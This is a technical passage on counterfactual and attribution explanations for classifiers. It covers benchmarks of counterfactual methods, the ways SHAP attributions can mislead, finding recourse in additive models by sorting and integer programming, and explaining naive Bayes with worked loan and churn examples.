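Dandl and colleagues compared WhatIf, NICE and MOC on six public datasets with 768 to 88,588 cases and 6 to 100 features. On each dataset they trained five models: a random forest, a boosted tree ensemble, a support vector machine, a logistic regression and a neural network. They set aside ten cases per dataset, which gave 300 combinations of model and case, and used each method to generate several counterfactuals in the opposite class for each combination. They discarded invalid counterfactuals and those beaten by another from the same method, then ranked the rest on proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

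WhatIf changed the most features and moved furthest from the original case, but its answers were close to the data because each one is a real case. MOC's answers changed fewer features on average than NICE's and were often nearer to the original, while NICE's were nearer to the data. MOC ranked first on a combined measure of all three criteria, with NICE close behind. WhatIf was the fastest. With 100 features, NICE took about twice as long as MOC on average, because the version in the package may have to test 5,050 candidates for each of its three rewards.

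MOC's narrow win deserves some caution because several members of the benchmark team had invented MOC, and the team scored the methods on the criteria that MOC optimises directly. The team had also tuned MOC's settings, though on other datasets, while NICE and WhatIf mostly ran with their defaults. These concerns apply less to the differences between NICE and WhatIf, which follow from how the two methods work.

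In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) ran a larger benchmark with 14 methods and 18 datasets, 13 of them for classification. They trained the models on five different splits of each dataset and gave every method the same models and data preparation. No method was best on every measure. Among those that explain one case at a time, CADEX stayed closest to the original inputs and DiCE changed the fewest features, but both produced counterfactuals that were less typical of the data. CCHVAE and PPCEF, which use learned models of what realistic data look like, almost always produced valid counterfactuals and scored well on plausibility. Average running times ranged from 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE to 474.4 seconds for CEGP.

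Furman and colleagues also tested methods that search for a single recommendation for a whole population. One of these, AReS, gave a valid answer for only 17% of cases on a census dataset, which is a reason for caution about publishing one piece of advice for all refused applicants.

Here too, one of the benchmark's creators, Furman, helped invent a method it tests, PPCEF. The benchmark measures plausibility with a density model of the same general type that PPCEF uses, which partly explains PPCEF's high plausibility. The classifiers were all logistic regressions or neural networks, so the benchmark doesn't show how the methods would rank on tree ensembles. None of the three methods in the R package was among the 14, so one can't combine the two benchmarks into a single ranking.

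### When the largest attribution belongs to a feature that changes nothing

If an attribution method has already ranked the features, it may seem unnecessary to search at all, because one could simply change the feature at the top of the list. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed an example in which this fails. A case has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, all of which are "yes", coded as 1. The system acts whenever its score is at least 1, and the score is

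A + B + 10·A·C + 10·B·C

For this case the score is 22. They computed attributions with SHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit. One starts with every feature at its default value, here 0, and switches the features to their real values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it is switched, over all possible orders. C adds nothing if it goes first, 10 if it goes second and 20 if it goes last, which averages to 10. A and B get 6 each.

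C has the largest attribution, but setting C to 0 leaves a score of 2 and the system still acts. The only way to reverse the decision is to set both A and B to 0.

One could apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, counting "act" as 1 and "do not act" as 0. C then correctly gets zero, and A and B get 0.5 each. However, A and B would get the same values in a system where changing either one was enough. Fernández-Loría and colleagues found this on the Lending Club loan with 15 explanations. When they allowed only the loan amount and income to change, each got a weight of 0.5, and changing either one would have secured the loan. They made the simulated lender stricter by lowering the highest acceptable risk of default by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant then had to change both, but each weight was still 0.5.

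Attributions measure how much each feature contributes to the score, so they can be correct and still be a poor guide to what would reverse a decision, as these examples show. In the example with three features, suppose the organisation raises its threshold from 1 to 5. Setting C to 0 now reverses the decision by itself, while setting only A or only B to 0 does not. The attributions for the score are the same as before, and C's large attribution already reflected how much the score depended on it. A manager choosing a threshold, or an auditor checking how heavily a model relies on a questionable feature, could learn more from that attribution than from a list of counterfactuals at the old threshold.

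Counterfactuals are of little use for judging how much a feature contributes, especially near the decision boundary. In the Facebook study, the simulated advertiser targeted anyone with a predicted probability above 41.1% of being over 50. One 34-year-old user, who had Liked 64 pages, had a predicted probability of 42%. Removing the Like for any one of Paul McCartney, Elvis Presley, Neil Young, Leonard Cohen or a website called Brain Pickings would have stopped the advert. Because the prediction was only about one percentage point above the threshold, removing any page that contributed slightly more than that was enough, and the five explanations don't show which page mattered most.

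## Additive models: when the effects of separate changes add up

For one family of classifiers, an explainer can find the fewest changes that alter a decision by sorting a short list and adding from the top. These are additive models, whose score is a constant plus one separate term for each feature:

score(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here β₀ is the constant, d is the number of features, and each term depends only on the value of its own feature. The classifier approves an applicant when the score is above zero.

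Logistic regression, a common model in credit scoring, is additive. Its score is the log-odds, and each term is a feature's value multiplied by a fixed number. A model of this kind scored the applicant whose log-odds rose by 0.06 for every extra £1,000 of income. A generalised additive model (GAM) lets each term be a curve, so the score could rise over the first few years in a job and then fall. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) considers three ways to build the curves: splines, which join pieces of polynomials; small neural networks, one for each feature; and explainable boosting machines, which add up many small decision trees.

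### One applicant and four possible changes

Suppose another applicant has log-odds of −1.2, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.23. Four changes would help her, and she has estimated how hard each would be, using a scale of her choosing.

| Change | Gain in log-odds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| raise her income by £15,000 | 0.9 | 10 |
| pay off £7,000 of debt | 0.7 | 4 |
| stay in her job two more years | 0.4 | 2.5 |
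| close two credit cards | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If she makes several changes at once, the constant and the terms for the unchanged features cancel when we subtract the old score from the new one. This leaves one difference, f_j(x′_j) − f_j(x_j), for each changed feature j, which is how much her score would change if she changed only that feature. The effect of a joint change is therefore the sum of the separate effects. Raising her income and paying off the debt adds 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 to her score.

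Knowing that a model is additive saves many queries. With twenty features that each take ten values, 181 queries are enough to calculate the scores of all 10²⁰ combinations: one query for the real case and nine for each feature.

### Why taking the largest gains first gives the fewest changes

The applicant's log-odds must rise by more than 1.2. The largest rise available from a single change is 0.9, from income, so she needs at least two changes. Adding the next largest, 0.7 from debt, brings the total rise to 1.6 and her log-odds to 0.4, so the bank lends.

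The same procedure works for any additive model. The explainer lists the gains in descending order, g₁ ≥ g₂ ≥ g₃ and so on, entering each feature once, at its most helpful value. It then goes down the list until the running total is large enough. No smaller number of changes could have worked. In any set of k changes, the largest gain is at most g₁, the second largest is at most g₂, and so on, so the total is at most g₁ + … + g_k. If the k largest gains fall short, every other set of k changes must fall short too.

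Lemaire and colleagues search this way, rerunning the check after each change. Barceló, Monet and colleagues prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) that the method is correct for linear models with yes-or-no features. They also prove that the same problem is NP-complete for neural networks, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. For models that use words or Facebook Likes, *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data* (2016) credits the proof to Martens and Provost, who invented the word-removal search. Their search can miss words that matter only in combination, but a linear model has no such words.

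The proof assumes that the explainer can find each feature's most helpful value. This is easy if a feature has only a few possible values, because the explainer can try them all. Bassan and colleagues show that it is also easy when the terms are splines. But they prove that finding the fewest changes becomes NP-complete when the terms are neural networks or boosted trees and the features can take a very large number of values.

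### The fewest changes may not be the cheapest

The two largest gains cost the applicant 14. She could do better.

| Changes | Total gain | Final log-odds | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt | 1.6 | 0.4 | 14 | lend |
| income, employment | 1.3 | 0.1 | 12.5 | lend |
| debt, employment | 1.1 | −0.1 | 6.5 | refuse |
| debt, employment, cards | 1.3 | 0.1 | 7 | lend |

The cheapest set that works changes three features and costs half as much as the set found by sorting features by gain. Sorting also misses the cheaper of the two pairs that work.

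When the changes have costs, the search becomes a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items they can into a bag that holds a limited weight. Suppose the applicant plans to make all four changes, for a total gain of 2.2 and a cost of 17, and then drops some to save as much cost as possible while giving up less than 1.0 of the gain. The changes she drops are the items in the bag, with their gains as weights and their costs as values. Her best choice is to drop the income change, which gives up 0.9 and saves 10.

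With four possible changes there are only 16 sets to compare, but with 30 there are more than a billion. A shortcut is to start with the changes that gain the most per unit of cost, though this doesn't always find the set with the lowest total cost. It does for this applicant, selecting cards, then debt, then employment. For someone with the same options and log-odds of −0.65, it would select cards and then debt, at a cost of 4.5, although paying off the debt alone would be enough and costs 4.

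### Log-odds add up and probabilities don't

In logistic regression, the quantity that adds up is the log-odds. The probabilities behave differently.

| Changes | Log-odds | Probability | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.2 | 0.231 | |
| income | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.194 |
| debt | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.146 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.367 |

The separate rises sum to 0.340, but the two changes together raise the probability by 0.367. A given gain in log-odds raises the probability most when it is near 0.5. The income change brings the applicant closer to 0.5, so paying off the debt afterwards adds 0.173 instead of 0.146. For someone who starts above 0.5, the sum of the separate rises overstates the combined rise. At log-odds of 1, the same two gains raise the probability by 0.139 and 0.114 separately but by only 0.200 together.

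Adding changes in probability can lead to a wrong conclusion about the decision itself. The three changes in the cheapest set raise the applicant's probability by 0.146, 0.079 and 0.037 when she makes them one at a time. Adding these to her original 0.231 gives 0.494, which suggests that the bank would still reject her. When she makes all three changes together, the classifier returns 0.525 and the bank approves the loan.

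Probability and log-odds are easy to confuse. Lemaire and colleagues define additivity in terms of differences in predicted probability, but for naive Bayes they prove that differences in log-odds are additive. The distinction matters in one of their examples, where they take a customer of a fictitious telecoms company with a 0.07 probability of leaving and change his details one at a time. Moving him from a one-year to a monthly contract raises the probability to 0.14. After two more changes it is 0.28, and moving him from DSL to fibre-optic internet then raises it to 0.48. In probability, the internet change looks almost three times as large as the contract change. In log-odds, the internet change is about 0.86 and the contract change about 0.77, and most of the apparent difference comes from the order in which Lemaire and colleagues made the changes.

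### Integer programming for linear models

Software for knapsack-like problems has existed for decades. One standard technique, integer programming, chooses whole numbers that minimise a total while satisfying a list of constraints. Here each possible change gets a variable that is 1 if the applicant makes it and 0 if she doesn't. The solver minimises

10·v_income + 4·v_debt + 2.5·v_employment + 0.5·v_cards

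on condition that

0.9·v_income + 0.7·v_debt + 0.4·v_employment + 0.2·v_cards > 1.2

If a feature has several possible new values, each value gets its own variable, and another constraint allows at most one of these variables to be 1. Once the solver has found the set with a total cost of 7, it can discard every set that includes the income change, because that change alone has a cost of 10.

*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) applied the technique to linear classifiers. The paper defines "recourse" as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features within her control. To rule out forbidden changes, the method leaves out the variables for them. A feature that nobody can change, such as age, gets no variables, and a feature that can only increase, such as level of education, gets variables only for higher values. In the paper's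 experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest allowed change or prove that no allowed change would alter the decision.

In an additive model, such a proof comes from adding up the available gains. Suppose our applicant can change neither her income nor her time in the job. Her remaining gains sum to 0.9, less than the 1.2 she needs, so no combination of them can get her the loan.

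Ustun and colleagues list several ways for one person to reverse a model's decision to refuse them credit. Raising the latest card payment from $0 to $790 would be enough on its own. With one more month at a zero balance, the payment would only need to be $515, and with one fewer month of low spending, $775. These two changes lower the required payment by $275 and $15. If their effects add up, making both changes should lower it by $290, to $500, which is the figure in the list.

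Ustun and colleagues also used the technique to check whole models. They measured the difficulty of a change by the largest shift in any one feature, in percentiles of the population, so a difficulty of 0.20 means that the person must move at least 20 percentiles on some feature. Using a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders, they trained several logistic regressions with increasingly strong penalties for using more features. Strengthening the penalty had little effect on accuracy, but it raised the median difficulty from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Ustun and colleagues suggest that a developer could replace it with one that records only recent defaults.

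An experiment on a second dataset compared a model trained on people of all ages with one trained only on people 35 and over. Both models approved the same share of applicants. For young adults, the median size of the change needed for approval was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. An accuracy score would not have shown the bank this difference.

### The same technique for curves

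*GAM Coach* (Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to explainable boosting machines. The training software for these models divides each numerical feature into a limited number of intervals, and the feature's score is constant within each one. A change can therefore affect the prediction only if it moves a feature into another interval. The solver has a finite list of gains to look up, which avoids the difficulty that Bassan and colleagues found with boosted trees in general.

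GAM Coach lets applicants adjust the cost of changing each feature. Marking a feature as "very easy" to change multiplies its cost by 0.1, marking it "very hard" multiplies the cost by 10, and marking it "impossible" removes the feature from the search. If our applicant expected a pay rise and marked income as very easy to change, its cost would fall from 10 to 1. The set of changes with the lowest total cost would then be income and employment, at 3.5.

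Wang and colleagues compared their method, GAM Coach, with two general-purpose searches, a genetic algorithm and a lookup of similar cases, on three datasets. For 378 refused applicants at Lending Club, GAM Coach changed 2.2 features on average, while the other two changed 10.3 and 10.8. On the other datasets, GAM Coach changed 2.1 and 2.4 features, while the others changed between 4.6 and 9.9. Wang and colleagues point out that no method could have beaten theirs on distance, because it finds the true minimum. The comparison still shows how far the other two methods' answers are from the best possible. On a dataset with 120 features, GAM Coach took between half a second and three seconds to produce a plan in a web browser.

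Wang and colleagues then asked 41 online workers to imagine that a lender had refused them and to look for a plan they would accept. Of these, 33 chose a plan that reflected preferences they had entered, and eight chose a default plan. They disagreed widely about how hard different changes would be. Six of the chosen plans were based on the loan size being very easy to change, and nine on it being impossible to change. The study had no control group and involved no real loans, so it is weak evidence about real applicants, but it suggests that a bank can't assume a given change is equally hard for everybody.

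Seven participants reported plans that made no sense to them. One person was given a plan to ask for $13 more and another to ask for $1,613 less. The solver was working correctly, but a GAM's curves can go up and down, and additivity guarantees only that the effect of changing one feature doesn't depend on the others.

### Correlated features and pairwise terms

In an additive model, the effects of separate changes add up even when the features are correlated. If someone enters a higher income and a smaller debt, the total gain is the sum of the two gains, however closely income and debt are related in the population. But the explanation can mislead a person who acts on it if changing one feature also changes another. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this. They give the example of credit utilisation, the share of a credit limit that someone is using, which also affects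 the person's credit score.

Suppose our applicant has to change employers to earn more, and losing her years in the job lowers her log-odds by 0.5. Raising her income and paying off her debt then adds 1.1 instead of 1.6, and the bank refuses her again. The explainer could still get this right by including the loss in the effect of the income change, but the information that earning more means losing those years would have to come from somewhere other than the classifier.

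A pairwise term, which depends on two features at once, does break the sum. Suppose that the model includes a term for income and debt together. It contributes 0 now, 0.3 if only her income changes, 0.2 if only her debt changes, and 0 if both do. The separate gains of 0.9 and 0.7 already include the 0.3 and the 0.2, which she loses when she makes both changes. The correction is

0 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.5

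so the joint gain is 0.9 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.1, which is not enough. Taking the largest gains first now goes wrong. After income and debt it would add employment and report three changes, although income and employment would have been enough without the debt.

GAM Coach handles pairwise terms by adding this correction to the integer program. Each pair of changes gets an extra variable z, which equals 1 when the applicant makes both changes and 0 otherwise. Three constraints enforce this: z ≤ v₁, z ≤ v₂ and z ≥ v₁ + v₂ − 1. The answer is still the smallest possible change, but the program grows quickly. The standard software for training these models allows up to ten pairwise terms by default, and ten terms between features with 32 intervals each can involve 10,240 pairs.

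Additive models also make it easier to find a related kind of explanation, but even a few interactions remove this advantage. A sufficient explanation is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. If the four changes in the first table are the only ones possible, our applicant's current income and number of cards guarantee her refusal, because the other two changes gain only 1.1. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, find a sufficient set with no unnecessary members in about the time it takes to sort a list. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) gives a fast method for finding the smallest such set when the terms are neural networks. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that once terms can combine even a small fixed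 number of features, finding the smallest set is in the same class of problems as it is for neural networks with no additive structure, a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP-complete problems.

### Additive approximations of a black box

Many classifiers are not additive, but an explainer can fit an additive model to one and search that model for counterfactuals instead. LIME's linear models are such approximations, and they are accurate at best near the case being explained. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019) tests a simple version that ranks features by their LIME or SHAP attributions and removes them in that order until the classifier's decision changes. Martens and Provost's search was usually faster than both the LIME and SHAP versions, though it took very long on some cases. With nonlinear models, it also found smaller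 counterfactuals on two of the datasets.

Wang and colleagues suggest solving the integer program on a linear approximation and running the answer through the original classifier. If the decision stays the same, they suggest excluding that answer and solving again. Any counterfactual that passes this check is valid, however poor the approximation. In the example with the pairwise term, suppose the applicant can't stay in her job for two more years. On an approximation built from the separate gains, the easiest plan that appears to work would be to change income and debt, and a single query would show that the bank would still refuse her.

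The approximation can also underestimate a gain, and checking the proposed plan against the classifier won't reveal this mistake. Suppose now that all four changes are possible and that the real classifier gives an extra 0.4 to people who both pay off debt and close cards. Those two changes would then gain 1.3 at a cost of only 4.5. The approximation predicts a gain of 0.9, so the solver instead proposes the plan with a cost of 7, which works but is wrongly presented as the lowest-cost plan.

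The same gap can make a bank wrongly conclude that an applicant has no way to get a loan. If she can change only her debt and her cards, the approximation predicts that she will be rejected whatever she does, even though those two changes would get her the loan. Ustun and colleagues therefore warn that a local linear model may help find changes that work, but can't be used to prove that a classifier offers someone no recourse.

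## Naive Bayes: a classifier whose explanations can be checked by hand

Naive Bayes is an additive model that anyone can build from a table of percentages and run by hand. It is good for testing explanation methods because anyone who doubts an explanation of one of its decisions can redo the arithmetic. Štrumbelj and Kononenko report that doctors are reluctant to rely on machine learning, and that naive Bayes is common in medical diagnosis partly because its predictions come with an explanation.

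### From percentages to a score

Suppose that a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 800 repaid and 200 defaulted. For each feature, it works out how common each value was in the two groups. (The figures are again fictional.)

| Value | Among those who repaid | Among those who defaulted | Ratio | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| temporary contract | 20% | 50% | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| permanent contract | 80% | 50% | 1.60 | 0.470 |
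| low income | 15% | 45% | 0.33 | −1.099 |
| medium income | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| high income | 35% | 15% | 2.33 | 0.847 |
| rents | 40% | 60% | 0.67 | −0.405 |
| owns a home | 60% | 40% | 1.50 | 0.405 |

A new applicant has a temporary contract and a low income, and she rents. Before the bank looks at her form, the odds that she will repay are 800 to 200, or 4. Naive Bayes multiplies these odds by the ratio for each of her values, which gives 4 × 0.40 × 0.33 × 0.67 ≈ 0.36. Her probability of repaying is therefore 0.26, so the bank refuses her.

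Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features are independent within each class. *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption* (2013) defines the model by this assumption. Among borrowers who repaid, low incomes would have to be as common on temporary contracts as on permanent ones, and the same would have to hold among those who defaulted. This is rarely true, which is why people call the method naive, or sometimes "idiot Bayes". The features can still be related in the population as a whole. Temporary contracts and low incomes are both more common among defaulters, so they tend to occur together.

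The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The probability of a class C is P(C) times the product of the terms P(xᵢ|C), divided by a total that is the same for every class. Dividing the probability of class C₁ by that of class C₂ cancels the total, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log [P(C₁|x) / P(C₂|x)] = log [P(C₁) / P(C₂)] + Σᵢ Wᵢ · log [P(xᵢ|C₁) / P(xᵢ|C₂)]

For our applicant this is 1.386 − 0.916 − 1.099 − 0.405 = −1.034.

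In the standard version, every weight Wᵢ is 1. Some software averages many naive Bayes models, each trained on a different selection of features, and the average is equivalent to a single model with weights between 0 and 1. With these weights, a ratio of 10 counts as about 6.0 if the feature's weight is 0.78 and about 1.1 if it is 0.04.

### A table of stored changes

Lemaire and colleagues suggest calculating the effect of every possible single change in advance and storing the results. Their table has one row for each person and one column for each value of each feature. The entry, Δ (delta), is the amount by which the log-odds of the target class C₁ would rise if that person's feature took that value:

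Δ = Wᵢ · ( log [P(x′ᵢ|C₁) / P(x′ᵢ|C₂)] − log [P(xᵢ|C₁) / P(xᵢ|C₂)] )

The paper contains two versions of this formula with opposite signs. The one here matches the later version, which the paper uses in its calculations.

The rows below are for our applicant and for a man with a permanent contract and a medium income who also rents. The target class is repayment.

| | Log-odds now | Temporary | Permanent | Low income | Medium income | High income | Rents | Owns |
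|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| refused applicant | −1.034 | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 1.322 | 1.946 | 0 | 0.811 |
| approved applicant | 1.674 | −1.386 | 0 | −1.322 | 0 | 0.624 | 0 | 0.811 |

The refused applicant needs her log-odds to rise by more than 1.034. A permanent contract, a medium income or a high income would each be enough alone, so each is a counterfactual. Owning a home is a semi-factual, because it would raise her probability from 0.26 to 0.44 and the bank would still refuse her.

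Because the model is additive, the bank can also add up the entries for a series of changes, which Lemaire and colleagues call a trajectory. No single change in the table would get the approved applicant refused, but if he lost his permanent contract and his income fell to low, his log-odds would drop by 2.708, putting him in the same position as the refused applicant. A company could use trajectories to find customers who are one step from the boundary and act before they cross it.

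The company can also use a clustering program to group people whose rows in the table are similar, then look for an action that suits each group. But in naive Bayes, the entries for a feature depend only on the person's current value for that feature. Both applicants rent, so both have 0.811 in the last column, although one is far more likely to repay. The groups therefore reflect people's current feature values.

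### The churn study

Lemaire and colleagues tried this on public data about 7,043 customers of a fictitious telecoms company in California. The task was to predict which customers would leave (churn). Of the 20 features, the training software kept 10 and divided their values into 36 intervals or groups. Each customer is already in one interval or group per feature, which leaves 26 changes to calculate and store.

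Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé (2023) report in *An Efficient Shapley Value Computation for the Naive Bayes Classifier* that the 10-feature naive Bayes model classified 80% of the customers in this dataset correctly. Always predicting that the customer would stay would have been right 73% of the time.

Before grouping the customers, the team dropped four features. The company can't change how long someone has been a customer, whether they are a senior citizen or whether they have dependents, and paperless billing had little effect on the groups. Clustering on the other six features produced four groups.

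| Group | Share of customers | Members predicted to leave | Suggested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | offer a one-year or two-year contract, though this is hard to sell |
| 2 | 24% | none | a preventive campaign about contracts or payment methods |
| 3 | 45% | 47% | offer online security or technical support, or a longer contract |
| 4 | 21% | none | do not offer a two-year contract |

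Group 3 contains almost everyone the model predicted would leave, so the company would know where to spend its money. The advice for group 4 needs more care, because moving a customer from a monthly to a two-year contract changes the log-odds by the same amount in every group. If the average effect of a two-year contract is worse in group 4, it can only be because its members currently have a different mix of contracts, which the company could have learned from its records.

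The number of intervals also affects the grouping. If two customers differ on a feature, their entries differ by the same amount in every column for that feature. Total charges has eight columns and payment method has two, so a given difference in log-odds adds four times as much to the squared distance between customers if it comes from total charges rather than payment method.

One could avoid this by storing one number for each feature, its term in the log-odds. Lemaire and Clérot (2026) measure distances between cases this way in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, and prove that, with two classes, exact Shapley values would give the same distances. For naive Bayes, a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale is its term minus the average of that term over the population. The average is the same for everyone, so it cancels when one compares two people, or a person with a changed version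 of herself. Δ is therefore the difference between two Shapley values. Lemaire and Clérot have not yet tested this distance for grouping customers.

### Two trajectories

This study includes the man whose probability of leaving rose from 0.07 to 0.48 over four changes. Here is each step on both scales.

| Change | Probability of leaving | Rise in probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
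| none | 0.07 | | |
| one-year contract to monthly | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| online security dropped | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| total charges from $1,889.50 to $80.28 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| DSL to fibre-optic internet | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.86 |

If the internet change came first, it would raise the probability from 0.07 to only 0.15. If the contract change came last, it would raise the probability from 0.30 to 0.48, and the contract would seem to matter more. On the log-odds scale, the two changes are too similar to tell which is larger from probabilities rounded to two decimals. The contract change could add between 0.65 and 0.89 to the log-odds, and the internet change between 0.82 and 0.91.

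Lemaire and colleagues define Δ as a difference in probability, but they calculated it in log-odds, so their study avoids an error that someone building a table from the definition could make by adding up the values. For this customer, the four changes made separately raise the probability of leaving by about 0.07, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.08. Making all four together raises it from 0.07 to 0.48, but adding the separate increases to the original 0.07 gives only 0.29. A company that relied on this sum would think the customer was in little danger of leaving.

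The other trajectory starts with a customer whose predicted probability of leaving is 0.59. Switching from electronic cheques to bank transfers lowers this to 0.50, and then raising total charges from $80.28 to $5,036.30 lowers it to 0.33. The change in charges therefore has the larger effect, lowering the probability by 0.17 and the log-odds by 0.71, compared with 0.09 and 0.36 for the change in payment method. The paper's commentary reverses this, describing payment method as having the largest effect and total charges the smallest.

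The trajectory should not include the payment step. According to the paper's list of groups, the software put electronic cheques and bank transfers in the same group, so the classifier can't tell them apart and Δ must be zero. Either the list or the trajectory contains a mistake.

The change in total charges is a more serious problem, because it could lead a company to act on impossible advice. Total charges are what a customer has paid since joining. At $80 a month, someone would need more than five years to get from $80 to $5,036, and their time as a customer would increase too. Lemaire and colleagues excluded time as a customer from the grouping because the company can't alter it, and they should have excluded total charges for the same reason. They acknowledge that it is surprising for higher charges to make a customer more loyal, but say the pattern is in the data. (In doing so they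 place $80.28 in the interval that ends at $69.23.) The pattern is probably there because people with high total charges have been customers for years, and such people seldom leave.

They did not check whether the changed customers were plausible, and left this for future work. They suggest using naive Bayes itself to calculate how probable each changed customer is, but that check would miss some impossible cases. For example, "no internet service" is a possible value for online security, so the table has an entry for giving this value to a customer who has fibre-optic internet, even though no such customer can exist. Naive Bayes would still calculate a probability by multiplying the separate percentages within each class, and the result could look ordinary. Searching the company's records for the combination would be a better test.

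### Why averaging over a feature differs from leaving it out

To find what naive Bayes would predict without a feature, one drops that feature's term from the sum. EXPLAIN instead averages the predictions over the feature's values, weighted by frequency. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko offered a proof that for naive Bayes the two procedures agree, and Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé repeat it. The proof writes the probability of a class C as

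P(C) · [P(x₁|C) / P(x₁)] · [P(x₂|C) / P(x₂)] · …

To hide x₂, we multiply the prediction for each of its values by that value's frequency, P(x₂), and add up the results. This frequency cancels the P(x₂) in the denominator, leaving the sum of P(x₂|C) over all values of x₂. That sum is 1, so x₂ drops out of the formula.

The algebra is right, but the formula does not describe the classifier, because the probabilities it produces need not add up to 1. Suppose that half of a bank's borrowers repay. Of those who repay, 90% own a home and 90% have savings, while each figure is 10% for those who default. Half of all borrowers therefore own a home, and half have savings. For an applicant with both, the formula gives a probability of repayment of 0.5 × (0.9/0.5) × (0.9/0.5) = 1.62, which is impossible.

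The real classifier divides 1.62 by the total for both classes, 1.62 + 0.02, and returns 0.988. This total changes when the applicant's savings change, so it doesn't cancel in the averaging. If she had no savings, the classifier would return 0.50.

| How the explainer hides her savings | Calculation | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| drop the term | odds of 9 from her home alone | 0.900 |
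| average, weighted by frequency | 0.50 × 0.988 + 0.50 × 0.50 | 0.744 |
| average, weighted by the model's conditional probabilities | 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.50 | 0.900 |

The 0.82 in the last row comes from the model. Since she owns a home, naive Bayes gives her a 90% chance of being someone who repays, so the chance that she has savings is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Weighting by frequency ignores her home, so it gives too much weight to the case in which she has no savings.

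The effect on the explanation is large. Under EXPLAIN's frequency weighting, her savings raise the probability by 0.244, whereas dropping the term gives an increase of 0.088. In log-odds, the increases are 3.33 and 2.20. The gap shrinks quickly when the features are weaker evidence. If the percentages were 60 and 40 instead of 90 and 10, the probability without her savings would be 0.596 with frequency weighting and 0.600 with the term dropped.

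EXPLAIN's answer is a correct average over the bank's borrowers, but it is not the prediction the same naive Bayes model would make without the feature.

The mistaken proof doesn't affect the experiments of Lemaire, Clérot and Boullé, because they calculated weight of evidence directly from each feature's term. They compared it with exact Shapley values on ten datasets, and the two rankings of the features were nearly the same, with average rank correlations between 0.82 and 1.00. Calculating all the Shapley values for a dataset of 48,842 people took less than ten seconds. KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any classifier, needed about twelve seconds for a single person in a dataset of 690.

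### When the model counts a fact twice

The independence assumption fails completely when two features contain the same information. Suppose a loan form asks for the applicant's income in pounds and again in euros. Half of all borrowers repay, and 90% of those who repay have a high income, compared with 10% of those who default. An applicant with a high income therefore has a 0.90 probability of repaying. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 9 for the income in pounds and by 9 again for the income in euros, which gives odds of 81 to 1 and a probability of 0.988.

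This can change decisions. Suppose the applicant has also missed several payments, which divides the odds by 20. The correct odds are 9/20, a probability of 0.31, so the bank should refuse. Naive Bayes gives odds of 81/20, a probability of 0.80, so the bank lends.

An explanation that attributes 2.20 in log-odds to income in pounds and another 2.20 to income in euros is right about the model, which uses both figures, even though the second gives the bank no new information. An explanation method that reported only 2.20 in total would better reflect the evidence that income provides, but it would describe the classifier less accurately, and an auditor would miss why the bank is lending to people it should refuse.

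Hiding one of the two features conditionally could also mislead the auditor, as with income and income tax. If the explainer takes the conditional probabilities from the bank's records, where the income in pounds always determines the income in euros, each version of income gets a contribution of zero. The naive Bayes model's conditional probabilities, which restored the right answer for savings, would give each version a contribution of 2.20, because the model assumes that the two incomes are independent within each class.

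Recording income twice also distorts counterfactuals. Changing the income to low in euros but not in pounds lowers the predicted probability to 0.50, but no honest applicant could submit that combination. Changing both lowers it to 0.012, while the true probability for someone with a low income is 0.10.

Weights can correct the double counting in the model itself. If each version of income has a weight of 0.5, the two together contribute 2.20 and the prediction is the correct 0.90. Something similar seems to have happened in the churn study. Customers without internet have "no" for internet service and "no internet service" for both online security and technical support. Because these values describe the same customers, the ratio is the same for all three features. The weights were 0.78, 0.15 and 0.04, which add up to 0.97, so the model counts the lack of internet about once instead of three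 times. If a customer cancelled her internet, all three features would still change together, and a company would have to add three entries from the table to see the effect.

### Exact explanations

Sorting the same stored differences also gives sufficient explanations, which are sets of facts that guarantee a decision. Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate this with a naive Bayes model that predicts whether radio listeners are young or older from which of four stations they like. 10% of listeners are young, so the prior log-odds of being young are −2.20. One listener likes stations 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4.

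| Fact | Among young listeners | Among older listeners | Log of ratio | Most that the score could fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| likes station 1 | 95% | 3% | 3.46 | 6.42 |
| dislikes station 2 | 95% | 5% | 2.94 | 5.89 |
| likes station 3 | 2% | 34% | −2.83 | 0 |
| dislikes station 4 | 80% | 25% | 1.16 | 2.49 |

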